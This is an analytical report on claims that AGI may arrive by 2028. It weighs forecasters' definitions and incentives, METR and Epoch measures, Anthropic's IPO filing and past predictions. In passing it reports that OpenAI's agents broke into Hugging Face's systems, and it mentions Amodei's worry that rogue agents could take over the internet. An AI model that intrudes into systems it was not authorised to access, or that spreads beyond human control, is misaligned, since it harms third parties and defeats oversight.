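# Is AGI a Year or Two Away? How Far to Believe Those Who Say So

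## What is claimed, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, which is roughly anything a person can do at a desk. It is a goal rather than a product, and people who use the term disagree about what would count as reaching it. Most progress towards it comes from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whose most capable systems are called frontier models. The public first used these models as chatbots, but many now work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a programmer's terminal and take many steps towards a goal with little or no human help.

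Until recently, even the people most worried about AI far beyond human ability tended to think it was perhaps a decade away. By November 2026, the American magazine Mother Jones reported, the same circle was talking about the next few years. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the point at which one generation of AI builds the next by itself "may be only 1–2 years away". The AI Futures Project, an independent group of forecasters, now expects AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027.

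In this report, "a year or two" means the period from December 2026 to the end of 2028. A short-timeline claim is one that AGI is likely, or has a substantial chance of arriving, by then.

### One system, three arrival dates

Suppose that in October 2027 an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI models. By the AI Futures Project's definitions, it has a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Anyone who forecast "AI that automates AI research by the end of 2027" could then claim to have been right.

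The same system may be poor at running a clinical trial or settling a lawsuit, because its makers trained it on neither. The group's milestone for that wider ability is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and so can automate all white-collar work. Suppose this takes until 2029, and an economist looking at the national accounts in 2031 still finds little unusual, because hospitals and law firms are still working out who is liable for the machine's mistakes. The same technical progress has then produced three dates, and whether a person who said "AGI by 2028" was right depends on which one she had in mind.

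The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence (systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task), and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. People who believe all three tend to treat them as a package. Their reason is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds up development further. If a company can set thousands of AIs to work around the clock on its next model, they argue, it will soon have a model that can do everything else.

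Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI. They think it requires things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data on kinds of work other than AI research. One can therefore accept all the evidence that AI is automating AI research and still not expect AI that does all white-collar work soon afterwards. His logic seems right, whether or not these things are really a bottleneck. The forecasters themselves leave a small gap between the milestones. They think SAR is likely in 2027 and give TED-AI a chance of between 35% and 65% before 2028.

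*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts, shows how much a definition can matter. AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they gave an even chance by 2047. It asked others the same about every occupation, and they gave an even chance by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, though it is hard to see how a machine could do all the tasks and not the occupations. Some of that gap must be noise in how people answer odd questions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

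Definitions also change while the date stays the same. When OpenAI announced its research roadmap in 2025, the goal for March 2028 was a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) keeps the month but describes an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". OpenAI may have softened its wording more than its goal, since a system capable of working alone can still have a supervisor. But a supervised researcher is easier to deliver and to announce. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked on the day that RSI looked like OpenAI's "new AGI", and many recent forecasts do concern the automation of AI research and don't use the term AGI.

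### What a date leaves out

A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 12% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years and "never". Her most likely year is 2028, but her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2030. She gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A journalist could truthfully write "expert says 2028 most likely" or "expert expects AGI around 2030", and readers would form different ideas of the same opinion.

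If 2028 ends without AGI, that won't show that this forecaster was wrong, because she gave that outcome a 70% chance. A 30% chance is still worth taking seriously if the event is a large one. Much of the disagreement about short timelines arises because some people say there is a real chance of AGI by 2028 and others hear that it will probably arrive by then.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, says which he means. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. That places his median in 2028, although he does not use the word. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports that his median for the same milestone has moved from about 2030 to 2027. OpenAI's March 2028 date is a different kind of claim because it is a target that managers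 have set for their staff, and people set targets for reasons other than believing that they will meet them.

Many of the forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues make SAR in 2027 conditional on no substantial slowdown, and Mowshowitz's surprise at the end of 2028 assumes that "we do nothing to slow down". That assumption is less safe in 2026 than it was a few years ago. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, and that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would be worth a great deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he went further and asked for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its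 next model (the long first stage of training, which uses vast amounts of data) from November to January, and may extend the delay. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The condition still roughly holds, because six weeks is a small part of a 25-month window and Google kept releasing models through the autumn. If Congress did pass a speed limit, though, the AI Futures Project's forecast would no longer apply, and nobody could score it. The overall probability also depends on how likely a slowdown is. If TED-AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown big enough to rule it out, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Those inputs are only illustrative, but for any forecast of this kind, the chance of arrival on time is lower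 than the headline number unless there is no chance of a slowdown.

### Three ways to measure progress

The forecasters draw on a few measures that come up constantly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A programming benchmark might consist of several hundred faults in real software, each with automatic tests that pass only if the repair works, and a model's score is the share of faults it repairs. Benchmarks are attractive because every model attempts the same tasks. But a machine usually has to do the marking, so the designers favour tasks with a clear right answer. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes this as a selection effect that leaves out the messiness of real work. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark is also no longer useful for comparing them.

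A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives a model the same tasks. Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, an article in the newsletter fasterplease, reported that in May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached the upper end of METR's range, at tasks that take people roughly 16 hours. It also reported METR's caution that measurements at that length are noisy.

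On tasks in this collection that take a human about sixteen hours, the model fails as often as it succeeds. People misread this number in two ways. They take sixteen hours to be the model's own working time, though it may finish in minutes, and they assume the model can do any job that fills two working days, though the number describes only this collection of tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. No single benchmark can cover both the weak models of 2023 and the strong ones of 2026, so Epoch AI, a research institute, borrows a method examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers so that the gap between them best predicts the models' actual scores. The further a model's ability is above a benchmark's difficulty, the closer its score should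 be to 100%. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so a model at 150 is not a fifth more intelligent than one at 125. Rates of progress, in points per year, can still be compared. Anthropic keeps its own index, the AECI. Noah Smith notes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, on Noahpinion, that some of the most striking recent evidence uses this internal index, along with data that outsiders cannot see.

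### The forecasts as they stand

That evidence is a METR report of 5 November 2026, which found Anthropic's models improving at very roughly twice their earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. Several forecasters changed their minds within days, so it matters whether a forecast was made before or after that date.

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, used three lectures in November to argue that much faster gains are likely within the next year or two. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, posted that "Superintelligence is arriving" but gave no date. Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, posted at the end of August that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.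 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, doubts that claim and says he has twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet but received no reply.

The longer dates come mostly from groups. Volunteers on the website Metaculus forecast answers to public questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, also gave a longer date, saying in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, belongs on this side with a caveat, because his view that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence is about the method and doesn't include a date.

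| Who | Stated | What arrives | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | Not likely in 2027 | None given |
| Mowshowitz (thezvi) | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027; absence by end of 2028 would surprise him | Nothing done to slow down |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
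| The same | Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same |
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Much faster gains, as AI automates AI research | Likely within a year or two | None given |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) | Will slow or stop if it cannot make the systems safe |
| LeCun | Sept 2026 | Human-level intelligence | No date; not through language models | None given |
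| Marcus | Sept 2026 | Superhuman AI at anything digital | Seriously doubts end of 2027 | None given |
| Musk, quoted by Marcus | Aug 2026 | The same | End of 2027 | None given |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI"; "first general AI system" | August 2028; October 2032 | None given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
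| Amodei | Jan 2026 | AI that builds its successor by itself | Perhaps early 2027 to early 2028 | None given |
| Karpathy | Oct 2025 | AGI | About a decade | None given |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | Science goes on undisrupted |

Everything from OpenAI's row down predates METR's report, including all the distant dates, some of which are old for this subject. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is the clearest case. In the month he gave it, he also said AI agents "just don't work", and within three months he had handed most of his own programming over to them, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). By October 2026, in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he was describing a small group of professionals who feel "the vertigo of the curve going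 vertical". He gave no new AGI date there, but it would be a mistake to quote the old one as his present view.

The later dates are also for harder milestones. The expert panel's 2050 forecast is for AI that beats a strong professional in every desk occupation, while the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is for AI that replaces one kind of worker at one kind of company. The two forecasts are compatible, though hardly anyone holds both. The experts' median also excludes scenarios in which AGI does not arrive this century, so a median that included them would be later still.

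The short dates have a different weakness. Five rows carry a November date, and the ones that point to 2027 moved largely because of one METR report about one company. If that report has a flaw, several rows of the table share it. The people who moved also know each other. Mother Jones describes a small world in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. They may still be right, but their agreement counts for less than the same agreement among strangers with separate evidence.

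### The case for not believing it

Plenty of educated people look at such a table and feel no need to work through it. Their reasons are respectable ones, and they fit together into an argument:

1. Many of the people who announce that AGI is near are insiders. They work for, lead or hold a stake in the companies that build frontier models, and they gain money, talent or influence if others believe them.
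2. Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one human would come around the end of 2025; his new date is two years later.
3. Present models are uneven. They produce striking results in mathematics and still make things up, which is not how anyone pictures a mind that can do all cognitive work.
4. Organisations adopt new technology slowly. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and many companies are not yet sure that they trust AI with the work.
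5. So the claim that AGI is likely, or has a substantial chance, by the end of 2028 is not credible.

Marcus makes the points about motive and failed dates most forcefully, and adds that there are still "a zillion things" smart people can usually do and machines struggle with. Williams sympathizes with the doubts about speed and scale but thinks none of them is decisive. Some of the premises behind the doubts are also questionable, including the one about past forecasts. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that over the last 18 months company leaders were only a little too optimistic and nearly everyone else underestimated progress.

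"Not credible" can also mean either that nobody should believe the claim merely because an insider makes it or that the claim is probably false. The speakers' motives and missed predictions support at most the first reading, since people with every reason to exaggerate may still be right. The second reading requires facts about the technology and the world it enters, and which facts matter depends on the milestone. A law firm that takes ten years to change its habits does not delay a system that automates research inside Anthropic. Uneven ability might keep AI from doing all white-collar work for a long time without delaying the automation of AI research, or it might hold up both, depending on where the weak spots are.

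## What developers gain from predicting AGI

Much of what the public hears about the arrival of AGI is interested testimony, meaning that it comes from people who gain if others believe it. When Dario Amodei writes that AI may soon build its own successor, he is describing the future product of a company he co-founded and partly owns. Elon Musk's forecasts also concern something he sells. Doubters are right to point out this interest, but how much it should change anyone's mind depends on how it influences the forecasts.

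A speaker can lie, telling investors that AGI will arrive in 2028 while privately expecting it in 2040. He can also hold a motivated belief, sincerely expecting AGI in 2028 but partly because his pay and standing depend on it and he looks harder for evidence that supports it. Or the cause can be selection, where people who already expected AGI soon were the ones who joined AI developers, and nobody's reasoning is at fault.

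Selection alone can make people at AI companies more likely than outsiders to expect AGI soon, even if nobody lies or learns anything at work that outsiders don't know. Suppose 200 of 1,000 machine learning graduates expect AGI within five years. Half of those 200 join an AI company because they want to be there when it happens, but only 50 of the other 800 do. Two-thirds of the companies' 150 recruits then expect AGI within five years, compared with a fifth of all the graduates.

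Lying, motivated belief and selection would each leave different evidence. Someone who privately expects AGI in 2040 is unlikely to give up money over an earlier date he doesn't believe in, so such sacrifices are evidence against lying. They are much weaker evidence against motivated belief, because someone who has talked himself into expecting AGI in 2028 will act on that belief too. Selection in who joins a developer can't explain why an employee later changes his forecast, so an insider's change of mind tends to be better evidence than his opinion.

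### How much an interest takes away

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and then hears an executive predict it. How far she should move depends on two numbers: how likely he was to make the prediction if AGI really is near, and how likely he was to make it if AGI isn't. Bayes' rule combines them with her starting point:

P(near | prediction) = P(prediction | near) × P(near) ÷ [P(prediction | near) × P(near) + P(prediction | not near) × P(not near)]

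Suppose an executive would predict AGI with probability 0.9 if it were near and 0.6 if it were not, because he has shares to sell either way. A listener who had put the chance of near-term AGI at 10% should raise her estimate to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%, after hearing him. A cautious academic with nothing to sell might make the same prediction with probability 0.6 if AGI were near and 0.15 if it were not. Hearing the academic instead should raise her estimate to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.135), or about 31%. The academic is less likely than the executive to make the prediction, but it raises her estimate more because he is four times as likely to make it if AGI is near as if it is not, while the executive is 1.5 times as likely.

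An executive's prediction that AGI is near is weaker evidence if he gains from making it. It would be evidence against AGI being near only if he were more likely to make it when AGI is far away. A company whose research had stalled might talk up AGI to keep its investors, but a company making real progress has the same motive and more results to support the claim.

A developer's silence would be more informative than a prediction of AGI. If the developer declined to predict it, someone who had put the probability that AGI is near at 10% should lower it to under 3%, because the developer would pass up the opportunity only one time in ten if AGI were near. For this reason, insiders' admissions about what their systems can't do deserve more attention than they get.

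Hearing the same prediction from several executives doesn't help much either. With the invented probabilities used here, five such predictions would raise a reader's estimate of the chance that AGI is near from 10% to about 46% if they were independent. But the executives hire from the same pool and watch each other's results, so the fifth prediction adds little to the first. The main dispute is over how often insiders would predict AGI soon if it were not near, which depends on what they gain by predicting it.

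### Investors, recruits and regulators

The most obvious gain is money from investors. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX were all still losing money, and such companies depend on what investors expect of their future. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, $500 billion a year later and $852 billion in March 2026. Current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of their own shares at the $500 billion valuation, so they had already benefited from high expectations.

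Anthropic went further and sold shares to the public. On 26 October 2026 it published its S-1, the registration statement American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before such a sale. It listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

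Very little of that money went to insiders on the day of the IPO. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of the 980 million shares were new ones, with the proceeds going to the company. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while the co-founders face restrictions for up to a year. Amodei therefore can't talk up the shares in November and sell all of his in December. By the time the last restriction lifts, most of 2027 will have passed, and anyone will be able to check what he said about that year against what happened.

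Anthropic's spending plans are harder to interpret. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the company has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Managers who privately expected AI to stall would be unlikely to commit that much, which is some evidence that they mean what they say. But the plans require fast-growing sales rather than AGI. Having signed, the managers also need to keep investors' confidence, which gives them a motive to believe their own predictions.

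Predictions of AGI may also attract staff. A talented researcher who thinks AGI is twenty years off can choose an employer for the salary or the city, but if she thinks it is two years off, she may feel that her next job matters more than any later one. There is little direct evidence for this. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited came because of a responsible practice it was known for, but this concerns safety rather than predictions about when AGI will arrive. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name such a practice because they want to fit in. Candidates might also profess short timelines to fit in, which would make the company look more united in its expectations than it is.

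The gain critics mention most is influence over regulation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would be so burdensome for new companies that only rich, established ones could comply. Predicting that AGI is near helps the case for such rules, because legislators who think they have two years may accept rules they would otherwise debate for ten. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that when he proposed slowing the race, his company was winning it and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

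Amodei's proposals only partly fit this charge. As thezvi reports, he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with it. A company trying to write its own rules would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Fixed compliance costs would still fall hardest on small rivals, so the proposals could help Anthropic even if that isn't their purpose.

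OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also used to give it a reason to announce that AGI had arrived, which is different from predicting it. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, its rights covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore keep its most valuable system to itself by declaring AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft's licence would run to 2032 and cover models built after AGI. OpenAI would still have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI. The companies removed that condition in April 2026, and the payments now run to 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technology can do. Articles that cite the clause as a current motive are therefore out of date.

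### What a securities filing adds

Executives mostly talk about AGI in essays, interviews and posts, where being wrong has few consequences for them. A registration statement exposes them to lawsuits. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them, as long as the document contained a false or misleading statement about something that matters to investors. Directors and the underwriting banks are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care. Investors suing over a blog post would generally have to prove that the author knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. SEC staff also review drafts and may ask a company to substantiate a claim or expand its account of a risk, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

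One paragraph of Anthropic's filing is directly relevant to short timelines. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as quoted in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Roughly, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise have made in two, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference.

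*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a paragraph by Anthropic. In the first, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models.

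Anthropic is very unlikely to have invented this determination, because its directors and banks would be exposed to liability if it had. Courts are more lenient about what the company expects from future models, because those expectations are forecasts rather than statements of fact. They mostly ask whether the speaker sincerely held the view and whether leaving out facts made it misleading. A sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong can pass that test. So the filing is good evidence that Anthropic's managers weren't lying, but they could still have fooled themselves about future models.

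Companies also have a reason to overstate risks in such documents, because shareholders sue over risks that were left out and rarely over those that were disclosed. Nearly a third of the 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and the finance professor Jay Ritter told the broadcaster that long lists are common. "May imminently meet" could be a lawyer's precaution. "Have met" is harder to explain that way, because the acceleration is also a selling point, and investors who paid more for the shares because of it would have grounds to sue if the claim were false. Still, as Zinner notes, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

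### Alexander's defence of the companies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the cynical account of the companies is plainly false. He is answering people who believe that executives warn of catastrophe in order to make their products sound powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, or to get rules that exclude their rivals. His case has three parts:

1. Experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried as the people who work there.
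2. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
3. If these plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he cites the AI Impacts survey of researchers, most of whom he describes as academics. He reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. That was the highest result, and the share was nearer 40% when the question was worded differently. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with Yann LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Bengio, who had not worked for a major AI company, began warning about it the same year.

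All this is about danger, while the short-timeline claim is about dates. Someone can believe that AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation and also that the danger is fifty years away. The survey's 2047 date is two decades later than the dates insiders now give. Many of the researchers would probably name an earlier year today, but their survey still can't be used to support the insiders on dates as it does on danger.

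His evidence about the leaders' past is strong but limited. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" ten months before he started OpenAI, and Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014, before he had any business in it. People don't usually begin a marketing campaign years before they have a product. But these men could have had such fears without expecting superintelligence soon. And if they founded AI companies because they already took superintelligence seriously, that is a clear case of selection, which clears them of lying but doesn't show whether their predictions are accurate.

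A developer that says its systems will soon do all the work of a research company gives investors a reason to buy its shares. Warning that those systems may kill everyone looks like a poor way to sell them, since governments might believe the warning and ban them, but a developer can predict that AGI is near without mentioning the danger.

Anthropic's S-1 suggests which message the company thinks investors want. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling its systems as mostly ordinary engineering, and played down its willingness to pay for safety. It presented AI that improves AI as its core business plan and claimed that it would lose to its rivals without it. If Anthropic were using fear to attract investors, one would expect to find most of it in the prospectus. Alexander is therefore probably right that the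 warnings of danger aren't advertising, but his argument is a much weaker defense of the predicted dates.

### People who paid for saying it

Evidence about dates has to come from people who lost something by acting on them. Alexander gives two cases. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions. Kokotajlo's case is more relevant to AGI dates than most because he went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose timelines are among the shortest published in detail. OpenAI later dropped its threat to departing staff's shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

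Coxon's case also provides inside testimony about what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say when they aren't addressing investors. According to Prospect, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he made a sacrifice to say so. If insiders privately expected AGI in 2040, somebody leaving on bad terms would have good reason to expose them.

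Neither case does much to rule out selection effects. Kokotajlo and Coxon chose to work at these companies, and they may already have held their beliefs when they joined. People who leave are also a biased sample. A researcher who resigns because she thinks the end is near is more likely to make the news than one who concludes that AGI is decades away and leaves to work on batteries.

Amodei's calls for a slowdown are the other main evidence of this kind, and they have become more convincing over time. In the first essay, in September, he wrote that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, and worried that a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He would have no reason to write that if he thought AGI was decades away. But he gave up little by calling for a slowdown. He argued that companies could slow down together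 "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the only step Anthropic took alone was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Even on that step, thezvi finds that the AI companies have not given evaluators the full, employee-like access they promised.

By the time of the second essay, Anthropic was making some sacrifices. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, the six-week delay to the next training run, and a 14-day wait before the company uses any newly trained model to do research on later ones. Amodei called the delays costly. In Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he says that six weeks is "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

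Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* independently supports that, reporting that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a six-week delay takes up nearly a quarter of that period. Anthropic had also indicated to investors in its S-1 that it would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting the evaluators, so the delay went beyond what it had told them to expect.

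The delay was partly convenient for the company. The essay appeared on 30 November, eleven days after the listing, when the company already had its $80 billion and the new shareholders would bear part of the cost. Three weeks earlier it had released new versions of its best models, so it had new products to sell during the delay. Part of the delay is for protecting its models from theft, which any company in its position would want to do. Even so, the delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that Amodei privately thinks AGI is far off. He might still have persuaded himself that it is near, and a company can delay a model because it is dangerous without having any view on when AGI will come.

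### The other side has interests too

Doubters who apply this reasoning to Amodei should also apply it to the people they quote against him. LeCun, the best-known scientific sceptic, runs an AI company worth about $3 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten. The company is developing an alternative to the language models behind Claude and ChatGPT. If language models reach human-level intelligence first, investors will have little reason to fund an alternative, so LeCun gains when people doubt that language models will do so.

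Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has more mixed incentives. In 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. Fear of AI could lead to rules limiting who may buy powerful chips, and Nvidia sells more of those than any other company. But Huang also gains when customers believe that AI will soon do much more, since they order chips years ahead. He benefits when people expect rapid progress without fearing it, so one would need to look at each of his statements to know which way to discount it.

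LeCun's argument may still be correct, and he doubted language models before he had this company. Bayes' rule applies to his claims in the same way as to the executive's. Given the comparison, it is inconsistent to treat insiders' optimism as salesmanship and their opponents' doubt as disinterested science.

Academics with no company are a better source of disinterested doubt, and some of them think the debate relies on the wrong experts. In Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists treat anyone from the industry with awe, whether they predict paradise or extinction, and put critics in a "sceptics box". The magazine adds that Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher and that hardly anybody asked what qualified him to forecast the fate of humanity. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University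 College London, warns in Prospect that rules built around "a future fantasy" neglect the power companies have now.

The complaint about credentials is reasonable, because training a language model doesn't teach anyone how hospitals buy software, what human intelligence consists of or how to put probabilities on the future. An engineer's prediction that AI will do all cognitive work by 2028 includes claims about many jobs the engineer has never seen done. Prospect also objects that AGI, as companies use the term, is a collection of abilities that happen to be measurable and profitable, and has little to do with general intelligence as scientists who study the mind understand it.

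But the argument is weaker for narrower milestones. Whether Anthropic will prefer its models to its research staff in 2027 depends on what happens inside Anthropic, and it could happen even if "general intelligence" is a confused idea. A researcher who watches the models work every day knows something about how likely that is, and a linguist's knowledge of language doesn't help much. Stilgoe's point is about what governments should attend to, and he could be entirely right even if AGI arrives in 2028.

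### Unreleased models

The best reason to listen to insiders is that they use systems nobody else has seen. A company trains a model, tests it and uses it in its own research before releasing it, so its staff know about more advanced AI than people who judge by the products on sale. Anthropic's pause on general releases will probably widen this gap. Staff also know which experiments failed, how much a new training method helped, and what the company forecasts for models it hasn't finished. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Outsiders can't check a figure like that, and Anthropic withheld much of the related evidence when METR published its findings on the company.

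Developers with inside access can still miss changes in the pace of progress. Anthropic admitted that it recognized a past acceleration only afterwards, although this was what its staff were best placed to see. Inside information is also less useful for predicting further ahead. Someone who has spent a month with an unreleased model knows a good deal about what customers will be able to do next spring, but far less about the end of 2028, because the models that will matter then don't exist yet. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had not begun the main training of its next model.

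Insiders sometimes use this knowledge to make claims that don't flatter them, and those claims are worth looking for. The day before Anthropic told investors that it had met its acceleration threshold, it published its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. According to Zinner, an alternative test for the threshold is whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing so, even though it was about to sell $81 billion of shares and had little to gain from saying this.

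## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been predicting dates for thinking machines since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Checking these forecasts doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, since a forecast of AGI by 1985 is wrong whether the speaker was lying, fooling himself or unlucky. Doubters say that such forecasts always fail. Todd says that lately almost everybody has expected too little progress. Each side can cite plenty of real forecasts, so a person's conclusion depends largely on which ones they count.

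### What a track record can show

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts with stated probabilities. Executives rarely state probabilities, and most have made only a few dated forecasts in public, so we can tell how early or late they were but not how well calibrated they are.

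When a record is that short, people tend to use a base rate instead, which is how often similar forecasts have come true. It is hard to decide which forecasts are similar enough to count, a choice known as picking a reference class. Suppose the head of an AI company says that AI will do all of a programmer's work by 2028. His forecast resembles the forecasts of human-level AI made since the 1950s, none of which has come true on time. It also resembles recent forecasts of AI test scores, which were mostly too low, and other promises by heads of AI companies, which have tended to come true late. A doubter who cites the old forecasts of human-level AI and an enthusiast who cites the recent test scores can both have their facts right.

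Until AGI arrives, every predicted arrival date that has passed must have been wrong. That would be as true the day before AGI arrived as it was in 1985. The unbroken run of failures shows that people began naming dates far too early, but it is weak evidence that the next date is wrong.

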